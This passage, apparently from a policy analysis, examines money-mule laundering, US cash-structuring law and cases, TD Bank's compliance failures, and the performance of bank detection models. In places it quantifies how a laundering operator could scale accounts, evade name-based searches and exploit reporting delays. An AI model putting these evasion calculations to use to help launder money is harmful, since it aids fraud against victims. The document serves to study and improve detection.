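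An operator who delivers $100 million in a year needs only 127 accounts running at a time, about three times as many as the hypothetical operator with 40. If each account lasts four days, he has to find 32 new ones a day. That is a lot for one gang, but far fewer than the roughly 650 that British firms closed each day in 2025. Delivering $100 million in a year therefore looks possible for a well-connected group, and the Spanish case suggests that at least one has come close.

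If the operator has one week instead of a year, he still needs 11,600 four-day accounts, but he has to find an average of about 1,650 a day instead of 32. That is two and a half times the rate at which British firms closed suspected mule accounts. Accounts that could last 30 days help him less than they would over a year, because he can use each one for only seven days. He needs 6,600 of them instead of 1,540.

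He could start collecting accounts months earlier. But unwitting mules who hear nothing from their employer may lose interest or grow suspicious, and people who rent out an account want their fee. Some recruiters also have to send people abroad to open accounts. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that most investigations in the 2023 operation crossed borders, either because the money moved between countries or because organised mules travelled to open accounts. A group that works this way cannot easily get fifty times as many accounts for one week. It would also have thousands of accounts active at once, and on the exposure view, that is when banks are most likely to connect them.

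A lower per-account limit makes the deadline harder to meet. If banks cut the $3,000 limit to $1,000, every number in the table triples. An operator with a year might make up for part of this by keeping his accounts quieter so they stay open longer, but an operator with a week doesn't have time for that.

He would do better to look for accounts with higher limits. If each account could send $100,000 a day for the whole week, and banks still froze 20%, he would need only about 200. Few new personal accounts could pass on that much without the bank asking questions, so he would have to rely mainly on established companies or on shell companies that a bank took for real ones. Banks' limits on new business customers therefore matter more against an operator in a hurry than the limits on a student's account.

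## What structuring prosecutions show about small transactions

An operator in a hurry needs accounts that can take large payments, but one with more time can try to keep each transaction so small that nobody adds them up. US courts have dealt with one form of this, splitting cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, since the early 1980s.

### How splitting cash became a crime

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were increasingly using banks. The Treasury then set the threshold for reporting cash transactions and required only banks to report, though it could have required customers to report too. A customer who bought a $9,000 cheque with cash at each of two banks therefore broke no reporting rule, and neither bank had to file a report because each purchase was below the threshold.

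Drug launderers took advantage of this. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes a 1983 case in which a man used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, under various names. Prosecutors charged him with concealing the cash from the government. He argued that he had no duty to report it, but the appeal court upheld the charge. Several other appeal courts did not consider such splitting a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors.

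Congress settled the question in October 1986 by enacting 31 U.S.C. 5324. It forbids anyone trying to evade the report from splitting a transaction, causing a bank not to file, or causing it to file a report with a material omission or false statement. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, published by TRAC, a data centre at Syracuse University, gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

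Two years later, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a Nevada casino. He came back after a week with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, so it lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500. At some banks he and his wife asked for one each, but cancelled the purchase when they heard that the bank would have to report it. He paid off $76,000 with eight of these cheques.

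A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but in January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, five to four. The law then punished only people who broke it "willfully", which the majority took to mean that Ratzlaf had to know that splitting the cash was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her example was a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Other people might split cash because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report must already know that the law regulates cash.

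The decision disrupted many prosecutions because agents had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Prosecutors had to drop pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence that September. Ginsburg's shop owner would now be guilty even if she had never heard of structuring, as long as she knew about the report and meant to avoid it.

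### Why more deposits make a stronger case

Splitting cash into smaller transactions at one bank on the same day may not avoid a report, because the bank adds up the day's transactions and files one, usually without the customer's knowledge. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found such reports in 87 of 235 seizure files, or 37%.

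Splitting cash deposits over several days or several banks avoids the report but leaves a pattern. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant split the cash, knew about the bank's duty to report, and meant to evade it. Each deposit is lawful on its own, so much of the evidence for his purpose comes from how regular the deposits are. One deposit of $9,500 could be a shop's takings for a good week, but fifty within a month are much harder to explain. Florêncio and Herley's calculation gives every small transfer the same chance of detection, whereas a structured deposit looks more suspicious when many others have come before it.

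A customer's behavior at the counter can also reveal structuring. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes a limousine business owner who deposited about $140,000 in about 15 visits over five months in 2007. On one visit he handed over two stacks of $10,000 for two different accounts. When the teller began to fill in a report, he removed $100 from each stack. A judge convicted him over that transaction, although prosecutors never alleged that the money came from a crime.

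### Reports from several banks

The larger cases that FinCEN has published involve more banks. FinCEN's *State Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring to Avoid BSA Reporting Requirements* describes a man with a history of fraud who opened accounts at several banks in one county and deposited more than $540,000 in two and a half weeks. His deposits ranged from $9,000 to $9,900, so he must have made at least 55. After the state attorney general's office heard about suspicious transactions, investigators found that other banks had filed suspicious activity reports on him during the same period. At his trial, he denied knowing about the reporting rule, but he had once told a teller who was preparing a report that he thought it was only for amounts over $10,000. The jury convicted him of nearly 60 offences.

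A mortgage broker split more than $600,000 into smaller transactions, according to FinCEN's *Mortgage Broker Pleads Guilty to Structuring Charges*. In one month he made nearly 30 deposits, worth over $260,000, at branches of several banks. A federal agent noticed one bank's report at a monthly meeting where investigators review such reports. A search then found others, from banks and from firms that sell money orders. According to one report, the broker had deposited money orders that appeared to come from several buyers but were signed in similar handwriting.

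The third man ran a charity and deposited over $1 million in more than a hundred cash transactions, sometimes at several branches on the same day. FinCEN's *Structuring and Tax Charges* (2010) says investigators found him while reviewing reports from several institutions, before anyone had complained about him. They also found that he had understated his income on a tax return.

In all three cases, investigators could combine reports from separate banks because the banks all send them to FinCEN. A bank looking only at its own customers would have seen a smaller total. Using more banks gave these men more chances to avoid a report on any one day, but it also meant more banks could report them as suspicious.

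However, the men mostly used their own names, so a search for one report on them could find the rest. The handlers who kept each mule's withdrawal below $10,000 produced a similar pattern overall, but a mule who did only one job made only one such withdrawal, so searching for that mule's name wouldn't find the others' withdrawals. Splitting the money among several people is no defence, but it is harder for investigators to notice unless something else connects the accounts, as the handwriting did for the broker.

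The reports are also slow. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects suspicious facts, and 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The man with $540,000 had finished his deposits before the 30-day deadline. The mortgage broker made nearly 20 more deposits, worth $185,000, 14 months after his busiest month. Such delays matter less when a depositor leaves the money in his account, where the government can seize it, but an operator who empties each account within days could lose little.

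### The launderer who made large deposits

Da Ying Sze moved hundreds of times as much cash as any of these men and made no effort to keep his deposits small. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024, describes his scheme. Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank, the tenth largest in the United States, from January 2018 to February 2021. He paid cash into the accounts of shell companies and other people, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and quickly moved it out by bank cheque or wire transfer. On 21 July 2020 he carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York while the account holder sat in the background. He carried out another for $290,000 at a second branch that day.

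Deposits of this size require a report, and the bank filed hundreds. But in 564 of them, which covered almost $413 million and averaged about $732,000 each, the bank failed to identify Sze as the person who had brought in the cash. Only 20 reports on the network contained any sign of him.

To deposit the same $413 million in amounts of $9,500, Sze's network would have needed about 43,500 deposits, or 68 a day for 21 months, weekends included. Splitting that much cash is impractical unless a great many people take part. Sze instead let the bank report the amounts and kept his name off the forms.

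Sze depended on the branch staff. He gave them more than $57,000 in gift cards, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through the bank. One of them, assistant branch manager Wilfredo Aquino, accepted over $11,000 in gift cards and processed about 1,680 bank cheques worth more than $92 million for the network. He knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him in a report. In July 2026, *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, announced Aquino's 46-month sentence.

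Other employees saw what was happening. In February 2021, one asked how buying more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Several had sent internal warnings, but the team that received them was understaffed. From August 2020, it told some branches to stop sending warnings about certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Some employees concluded that the bank was willing to accept the risk.

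The bank's software didn't make up for this. In about 2011, the bank switched off its rules for detecting large cash transactions by businesses, and it left them off until late 2022. One of those rules would have raised 271 more alerts on the network's business accounts. Managers also kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. From 2018 to 2021, the bank took nearly four months on average to close an account it had judged too risky. Sze's network and another group moved a further $168 million after the bank decided to close their accounts.

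Sze had tried many institutions and found TD Bank by far the most permissive. Nearly three quarters of the $653 million he admitted laundering went through it. Banks willing to take so much cash seem to have been much harder for him to find than people willing to lend him their names. Even so, federal agents had been watching him for months by the spring of 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Criminal Money Laundering Scams That Cost TD Bank Billions* (2025). The bank agreed to pay over $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

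### Cash machine withdrawals of $200

Other launderers did use small transactions at TD Bank. They paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five bank employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to help them. Through the accounts these employees opened, the launderers moved more than $39 million to Colombia in 194,940 withdrawals, averaging $200 each.

The launderers got around the daily withdrawal limit with extra cards as well as extra accounts. The bank's policy allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but the bank had no effective way to enforce this, and one network obtained as many as 46 for a single account. The network could then withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account. As in the Japanese thefts, the limit did little to restrict the total because it did not apply to the account as a whole.

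The bank noticed the scheme despite the small amounts. Around April 2019, its analysts examined 74 accounts that were sending money to Colombia. They described when and where the withdrawals took place and noticed that some accounts shared an address and opening date. They recommended that the bank train its branches, look for corrupt employees and reconsider how it opened accounts. Senior compliance managers saw the findings that year, but the bank dropped the proposed changes because they would have inconvenienced customers and required more staff.

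Withdrawals in Colombia from the bank's accounts grew from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. In 2021, customers made 675,570 withdrawals from 12,227 accounts, an average of about $225 per withdrawal and $12,400 per account. Some of these customers may have been ordinary travellers or people with family in Colombia. But the bank knew about the method while its use was growing, and it failed mainly in how it responded.

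### The cases nobody discovered

The record of prosecutions leaves out anyone who split cash and never attracted attention. FinCEN publishes its examples partly to show how useful the banks' reports are, so they are bound to overrepresent cases in which the reports worked. TRAC's page lists only four convictions under the structuring law for fiscal year 2026, and that count may be incomplete. Nobody can infer from so few convictions how many people split cash or what share of them escape.

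Small amounts are probably the easiest to miss. A person who deposits $9,000 three times over several months may never give a bank reason to suspect anything, so the published cases can't show that splitting $27,000 is likely to fail. They are better evidence about larger sums. A depositor with $1 million has to make more than a hundred such deposits, and each one gives a teller or an investigator another chance to notice him.

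Sze's choices also offer some indirect evidence that small deposits could not have safely hidden hundreds of millions of dollars. He had a strong reason to find out what worked, and he still chose large deposits and bribes, even though any of several employees could have revealed the bribes. But he may have made large deposits simply because TD Bank let him. At a stricter bank, he might have split the cash among more people, and investigators might have taken longer to find him or never found him.

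### When the money is lawful

A detector that relies on deposits just below $10,000 also flags people with no other crime to hide. Auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which IRS criminal investigators had seized money mainly because they suspected structuring. The seizures used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. In 252 of the 278 cases where the auditors could determine the source of the money (91%), they found no evidence that it came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one.

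Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

The files show that the investigators relied heavily on the pattern of transactions. Of the 235 files with enough detail, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which suggests that those owners did not always care whether the bank filed a report. Agents interviewed most owners only after seizing the money. In 54 of the 229 interviews that the auditors reviewed, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted cash transactions. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no evidence that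 agents had considered the explanation.

The pattern identified structuring better than it identified criminal enterprises. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner knew about the reporting rule and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. Most of these people may well have broken the law, but the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and TIGTA concluded that the IRS had not run it in a way that served this goal.

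The 91% is the share of seizure cases that involved lawful money, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of all innocent accounts that a detector flags. The two can differ widely when launderers are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 honest cash businesses and ten that launder money. A rule that flags all ten launderers and only 1% of the honest businesses would flag 100 honest ones, or 91% of all the businesses it flags.

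The way investigators chose their cases may have raised the figure further. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement, and participating police forces could request up to 80% of the proceeds. An ordinary business with money in the bank would have been an easier target than a drug gang. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the figure came from the weakness of the pattern and how much came from investigators' choice of cases.

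In a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the IRS pointed out that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. In October 2014, however, it had stopped pursuing forfeitures based only on the structuring of lawful money, except in special circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. In 2016, the IRS began sending about 1,800 letters explaining how owners could ask for their money back.

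### New guidance and proposed thresholds

Banks now have more freedom to ignore deposits near the threshold. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025), issued with the bank regulators, states that one or more transactions near $10,000 require a suspicious activity report only if the bank has some reason to suspect evasion. The bank also doesn't have to do a separate review after filing a report to see whether the activity has continued.

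The guidance doesn't change the law, and FinCEN's published cases would probably still qualify as suspicious. A bank has good reason to suspect a customer who makes dozens of deposits within weeks, or who takes $100 off a stack when the teller reaches for a form. The guidance should mainly spare customers like Ginsburg's shop owner, as long as they do nothing else unusual. It could also spare a mule who makes a single withdrawal just below the threshold.

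The U.S. Senate's *S. 3017* (2025) and the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would both raise the reporting threshold from $10,000 to $30,000, and the House bill would also require an update every five years. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a letter in which House Republicans urged FinCEN to act and put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that the Treasury was also considering a higher threshold but had left it out of its recent rule proposal.

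PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that set a much lower reporting threshold for some money services businesses near the southwest border. From March to early September 2026, they had to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that in November the authorities withdrew a plan to make banks keep records of some international transfers above $250, so the threshold for those records remains $3,000.

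A threshold of $30,000 would give honest businesses less reason to split their cash, but it would also make structuring harder to recognise. The man who deposited $540,000 could have stayed below that threshold with 19 deposits of $29,500 instead of 57 of $9,500. Banks would still have to look for suspicious transactions, but they would have a third as many deposits to reveal the pattern.

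## How well banks find linked mule accounts

To find an operator's mules, a bank has to look for connections between their accounts in its payment and customer records. Searching for one name, which worked in the structuring cases, does not find them.

### Why rules for single transfers miss mules

Banks still rely heavily on fixed rules to monitor payments. A typical rule raises an alert when a customer pays more than a certain number of new payees within a few days. If a bank sets that number low enough to catch careful mules, it also flags many honest customers, whom its analysts then have to review.

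Often no single transfer is unusual. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, give the example of a mule who receives a salary-sized sum, sends money on the same day and withdraws cash. Many honest customers do the same on payday. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, point out that many rules total the payments between each pair of people separately. When one person sends money to five mules, the bank checks five small totals instead of the whole sum.

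A bank can do better by looking at many features of a customer together. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Singapore bank OCBC has put into use. The model uses 280 features of each customer, including the ratio of money in to money out, the age of the newest account, and links to customers the bank has already reported as suspicious. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

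Under OCBC's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month as mules. With the new model, they confirmed 89% of 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. These figures come from real customers, but from only one bank and one month of live use.

It is harder to say how many mules OCBC still misses. The model found 82% of the mules in a test on earlier cases, but the test included only cases that analysts had reviewed. Analysts can review only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases that the model scores each week, and the 82% figure doesn't count mules in unreviewed cases as misses.

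### How a graph model scores an account

OCBC's model reduces each customer to a row of figures, a few of which describe connected customers. A graph model keeps the connections themselves. Ahmad and Deodhar built theirs directly from a bank database. Each account, customer, transaction, payee, address, postal code and branch becomes a node in the graph, and two nodes are linked when one record refers to the other, as a transaction refers to its payee.

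The model then works in four steps:

1. It turns each record into a list of 128 numbers. For a transaction, these reflect details such as the amount, the type of payment and how long ago it took place.
2. It updates each node's list by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours. The weights in this calculation differ for each kind of link.
3. It repeats the update twice, so information can travel up to three links.
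4. It converts the account's final list into a score between 0 and 1, and flags the account if the score is above a chosen threshold, here 0.64.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, a program adjusts them until the scores fit accounts whose status is already known.

Suppose Anna and Ben share an address but have never paid each other. Information about Ben's payments reaches his account in the first round, the address in the second, and Anna's account in the third. Her score can therefore reflect that both of them forward strangers' money within hours. If the bank confirms Ben as a mule, that doesn't by itself raise her score, because the model's inputs don't include which neighbours are known mules.

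Accounts that share a payee are further apart. If Anna and Carl pay the same person, their accounts are four links apart, so three rounds bring in Carl's payment to that person but not his account's other activity.

### The test on Indian bank accounts

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, which India's central bank set up, has released records of about 400 million transactions at Indian institutions from July 2020 to July 2025. Ahmad and Deodhar used 94,063 labelled accounts from this collection, of which 2,488 (2.6%) were confirmed mules. They trained the models on 70% of the accounts, chose the thresholds on another 15% and tested them on the remaining 14,110 accounts, which included 373 mules.

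The researchers had to keep the models from using evidence that exists only because a bank has already caught the mule. For example, a frozen account stops making payments, and a model could learn to identify mules by that lack of payments. The researchers removed the columns that recorded freezes and the reasons for alerts. They also gave every account its own cutoff date and excluded all later transactions, including those of its neighbours. For a mule, the cutoff was one day before the flag date, which was the date the investigation ended. For other accounts, it was one day before the last transaction.

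The table compares their graph model with another graph model, RelGNN, and with three tree models. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were mules.

| Model | Uses links | Mules found, of 373 | Honest accounts flagged | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's model | Yes | 337 | 68 | 83% | 0.50% |
| RelGNN | Yes | 295 | 76 | 80% | 0.55% |
| XGBoost | No | 236 | 88 | 73% | 0.64% |
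| CatBoost | No | 229 | 98 | 70% | 0.71% |
| LightGBM | No | 222 | 58 | 79% | 0.42% |

Among the tree models, LightGBM had the best balance of precision and mules found, but it missed 115 mules that the graph model found. XGBoost found slightly more mules than LightGBM but raised more false alarms. The tree models used the same account histories as the graph model, summarised in 58 features, but had no information about neighbouring accounts. Ahmad and Deodhar think the tree models probably did worse because they lacked the links between accounts and because the summaries lose the order of payments.

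That explanation is plausible, but the comparison may overstate the advantage of graph models. Ahmad and Deodhar did not give their tree models summaries of each account's neighbours, although they cite an earlier benchmark in which tree models with such summaries matched specialised graph detectors on ten datasets. Giving the graph model more neighbours also improved its overall ranking by almost as much as its lead over the tree models.

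The tree models were also better at the very top of the list. Of the 100 accounts that XGBoost scored highest, 99 were mules, compared with 92 of the graph model's top 100. But the graph model had more mules in its top 500, with 340 compared with about 280 for each tree model. A bank that can investigate only a few accounts might therefore prefer a tree model.

### When mules are rarer

In the test group, about one account in 38 was a mule. If mules are rarer than that among a bank's customers, precision falls even if the model catches the same share of mules and wrongly flags the same share of other accounts.

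Take a million accounts of which one in a thousand is a mule. The graph model would find 90.3% of the 1,000 mules, or about 903. It would also flag 0.5% of the 999,000 honest accounts, or about 4,900. Only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be mules:

*precision = 903 / (903 + 4,900) ≈ 15%*

The next table applies the same rates to other proportions of mules.

| Mules among accounts | Mules flagged per million accounts | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
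|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 38, as in the test | about 23,900 | about 4,800 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | about 9,000 | about 4,900 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 903 | about 4,900 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 90 | about 4,900 | 2% |

When mules make up a smaller share of accounts, a bank finds fewer of them but flags almost as many honest customers. Nobody knows the true share. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), a joint experiment with the Bank of England, assumed that 1% of accounts were illicit, partly on expert advice. At that rate, about two thirds of the graph model's alerts would be correct.

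At one in a thousand, the bank would have about 5,800 alerts to review. OCBC's three analysts review about 100 a week, so a team of that size would need more than a year to review them all. Investigators' time is a common constraint. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) argues that a system that produces more alerts than investigators can handle is unusable, however well it scores in tests.

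A bank could raise the threshold and investigate only the highest scores. If it set the threshold at each model's 100th-highest score in the Indian test, and one account in a thousand were a mule, XGBoost would flag about 265 mules and 73 honest customers per million accounts, a precision of 78%. The graph model would flag about 247 mules and 580 honest customers, a precision of 30%. The XGBoost estimate is based on a single false alarm in the test, so its true precision could be much lower. With either model, the bank would miss about three quarters of the mules.

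Analysts also need a reason for each alert before they act against a customer, and graph models are hard to interpret. Even for its tree model, OCBC uses a language model to explain the ten features that most affected a score. Analysts said the explanations helped them judge alerts more quickly. But in tests, the language models sometimes exaggerated a feature's effect, occasionally by a factor of ten.

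### Missed rings and late flags

The labels in the Indian data come from past investigations. An account counts as innocent unless investigators confirmed it as a mule, so the models learn to treat undetected rings as normal. Some of the 68 false alarms may therefore be mules, which would make the true precision higher than the measured one. But the 373 mules include only those that investigators caught, and the model may find far fewer than 90% of the others.

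The accounts were probably easier to recognise because Ahmad and Deodhar assigned them to the training and test data at random. If investigators had caught ten members of one ring, on average about seven would be in the training data and one or two in the test data. A model could then recognise the ones in the test data partly by what they shared with the others, but a bank facing a new ring has no such examples.

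The cutoff dates for innocent accounts may also help the model. A customer who used her account until July 2025 gets a cutoff in that month, while a mule's cutoff can fall at any time in the five years. The model uses the age of each record relative to the cutoff. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that the model could pick up patterns in how they chose the dates, and suggest tying the cutoff to an event that doesn't depend on the account's activity.

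Finding a mule one day before the flag date also helps victims only a little. An account that passes on $3,000 a day for 30 days moves $90,000, and closing it a day earlier saves only $3,000. To measure early detection, researchers would have to move the cutoff back by a week or a month and count how many mules the model still finds. Some evidence is encouraging. Analysts at OCBC said that accounts flagged before much money had moved often showed criminal activity within a few weeks, but the bank has not published a count of these cases.

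Ahmad and Deodhar's model also scores each account separately, so its results don't show how many rings a bank would break up. A 90% detection rate could mean that the bank finds 36 of an operator's 40 accounts, or that it finds every account of nine operators and none belonging to a tenth, who carries on as before. The difference matters a great deal for the exposure view.

### Searching for the shape of a scheme

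Other researchers look directly for the group of linked accounts. GARG-AML, a method by Deprez and colleagues, measures how closely the payments around an account resemble "smurfing" (loosely, splitting a sum among many accounts). In the simplest pattern, one account pays several mules, who all pay the same final account and never pay each other.

When there is only one final account, the score is:

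*share of the middle accounts that pay the final account − share of pairs of middle accounts that pay each other*

If an account pays five people, four of whom pay the same final account, the first share is 0.8. Five people make ten pairs, and if one of those pairs exchanges money, the second share is 0.1. The score is 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. An analyst can easily check this calculation, but it ignores amounts and dates. An employer whose five workers rent from the same landlord could also get a high score.

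Deprez and colleagues tested the method on 66 randomly generated networks, to which they added patterns of two to ten mules each. When the patterns had no connection to the rest of the network, a decision tree that used the scores placed nearly eight pattern members among its ten most suspicious accounts. When existing accounts served as the mules, the number fell to about three and a half. Recruited mules usually have payments of their own, so the lower result is probably closer to what a bank would get.

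They then used a simulated economy with about 515,000 accounts, counting an account as a launderer if more than 10% of its transactions were illicit. Of the 1,000 accounts that the best version of GARG-AML scored highest, 175 were launderers. A graph neural network, the same general type of model as Ahmad and Deodhar's, found 717 when it also had data on each account's payments, such as amounts and numbers of counterparties. With only the number of connections, it found 40. The shape of the network was therefore much less useful without payment data.

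Real data on groups of linked accounts is scarce. *Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection* (2025) uses anonymised records of about a million accounts from the Dutch bank Rabobank. It starts with suspicious loops, in which money returns to the account it came from, and narrows them to a small subset of concentrated groups. This can help a bank decide where to look first, but it does not confirm that any of the groups committed a crime.

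### What one bank cannot see

*Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that when one bank sends a payment to another, both know its amount, time, direction and currency. But the sending bank cannot see the receiving customer's other payments. If its customer pays five people at five banks, it cannot tell whether those people all forward the money to the same account.

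In a simulation by Deprez and colleagues, a single bank could see, on average, only 7% of the network within two steps of its customers. With that limited view, the detection method GARG-AML no longer worked reliably. Pooling the records of the 50 largest banks raised the visible share to 42%, and the method then did about as well as it did on the full network, where its performance was only modest.

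Project Hertha found a smaller loss, also with artificial data. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each system could flag 1% of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator, which could follow money between banks but had few details about customers, found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%.

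The two experiments differ because GARG-AML depends on the pattern of payments, while Hertha's banks also knew about their customers' cash deposits, income and past behaviour. A bank that sees only some of the payments can still notice when a student's account suddenly behaves like a business account. A large mule operator would run complex schemes that use many accounts at different banks. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, the shared scores helped most with schemes of this kind, and doubled detection accuracy for some of them.

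Banks often cannot pool their records, for legal and commercial reasons. In federated learning, each bank trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) argues that this does not solve the problem, because each bank still has only its own part of a pattern that spans several banks. The banks also need to exchange some information about the connections.

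### Matching groups at Alipay and a bank

*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such an exchange with real transactions from the Chinese payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank. The method looks for money that leaves a source account at one institution, passes through many other accounts, and collects in a destination account at the other institution.

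Each institution traces the money from or to each of its accounts and lists the payments that cross to the other institution. If the list for a source account at Alipay closely matches the list for a destination account at the bank, the two accounts may belong to one scheme. The method measures the match by the share of all listed payments that appear on both lists, the same kind of measure SynchroTrap used to compare two Facebook accounts.

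Each institution keeps its lists to itself and converts them into short codes, chosen so that similar lists are likely to share some codes. It stores the codes in a compact table called a Bloom filter. The other institution can check whether a code is in the table, and the answer is either "no" or "probably". When enough codes match, the two institutions identify the accounts at each end and trace the ones in between.

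The data covered more than 200 million accounts and 300 million transactions, and about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions remained after cleaning. Tian and colleagues took a random sample of 100 of the groups they detected and checked whether anyone had reported the accounts as illicit:

| Accounts in the group | Groups |
|---|---:|
| More than half illicit | 59 |
| At least one illicit, but not more than half | 39 |
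| Not money laundering | 2 |

This is the best evidence here that two institutions can find laundering groups together without giving each other their full records. With a sample of 100, the true share of mostly illicit groups is probably between about 49% and 69%. The 39 mixed groups are harder to judge, because a group of 50 accounts with one illicit member might be a ring that investigators had barely noticed, or 49 innocent people who dealt with one criminal.

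Tian and colleagues kept the total number of detected groups confidential, so readers can't work out how many illicit accounts they found or what share of the accounts in the data these were. The check also relied on earlier reports, so the institutions already knew about many of these accounts. The method assumes that laundering groups are usually large and ignores lists of only a few payments, so it could miss a small gang.

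The real groups were also much more complicated than the simulated ones, mixing several patterns, including loops and payments from many accounts to many others. On one artificial dataset, the method found 92% of the launderers with 98% precision. Because real groups are more complicated, high scores on simulated schemes may be a poor guide to how a detector would perform at a bank.

### Operators who change their methods

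Detectors learn from past cases, but criminals' methods change. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) finds that models for monitoring cryptocurrency can do well in standard tests and still lead to large, lasting losses once conditions change. It warns in particular about tests that mix old and new data at random, which is how Ahmad and Deodhar divided their accounts. OCBC used a stricter test, in which the training data came from before the test period. But a month of live use is too short to show how mule recruiters would respond.

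Project Hertha tested how well banks detect unfamiliar schemes by leaving three of its ten scheme types out of the training data. Banks alone found 52% of the accounts in familiar types but only 33% in new types. With the payment operator's scores, they found 57% and 41% respectively. The scores helped more with new types, though banks still found a smaller share of those accounts than they found in familiar types without the scores.

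In Hertha, models that looked for anything unusual, without examples of past crimes, were far worse at detecting new schemes than models trained on older ones. Using only the payment system's data, a model without examples found 5% of the accounts in new schemes, while a trained model found 31%. Honest customers also do many unusual things, and more than nine in ten alerts from the model without examples were false.

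A more advanced model improved the results for new schemes. The payment system's average precision, which combines precision with the share of illicit accounts found, rose from 0.10 to 0.23 for these schemes, still only about half its score for familiar ones. The new schemes were also patterns that Hertha's designers had written in advance. A real operator can watch which accounts banks close and adapt, and none of these experiments included an opponent who did that.

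An operator who changes methods gains some time, because a bank can't retrain its model on the new method until it catches someone using it and confirms the case. Until then, the accounts involved are labelled innocent in the training data. A bank that investigates only the accounts with the highest model scores may take longer to catch up, and could reduce this risk by also investigating some with low scores.

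Changing methods can also be expensive for the operator. Deprez and colleagues note that sending money through more layers of mules means paying more people and trusting them not to steal it. Longer chains also use up more accounts. A detector can therefore reduce the operator's earnings even if he evades it.

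## Limits and freezes that follow the person instead of the account

When a bank closes a mule's account, the operator can sometimes keep using the same method because the mule may have accounts at other banks that still treat her as an ordinary customer. Authorities in Thailand, India, Singapore and Britain have tried to close this gap by sharing what one bank knows about a mule, and in some cases by restricting all of her accounts.

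Applying limits and freezes to the person instead of the account could greatly reduce the supply of accounts. The hypothetical operator who gains ten accounts a day needs two recruits a day if each opens five accounts, but ten if each can open only one. The Spanish group used 67 front men to hold about 800 accounts, so banks could in principle have shut down all of the accounts by identifying those 67 people.

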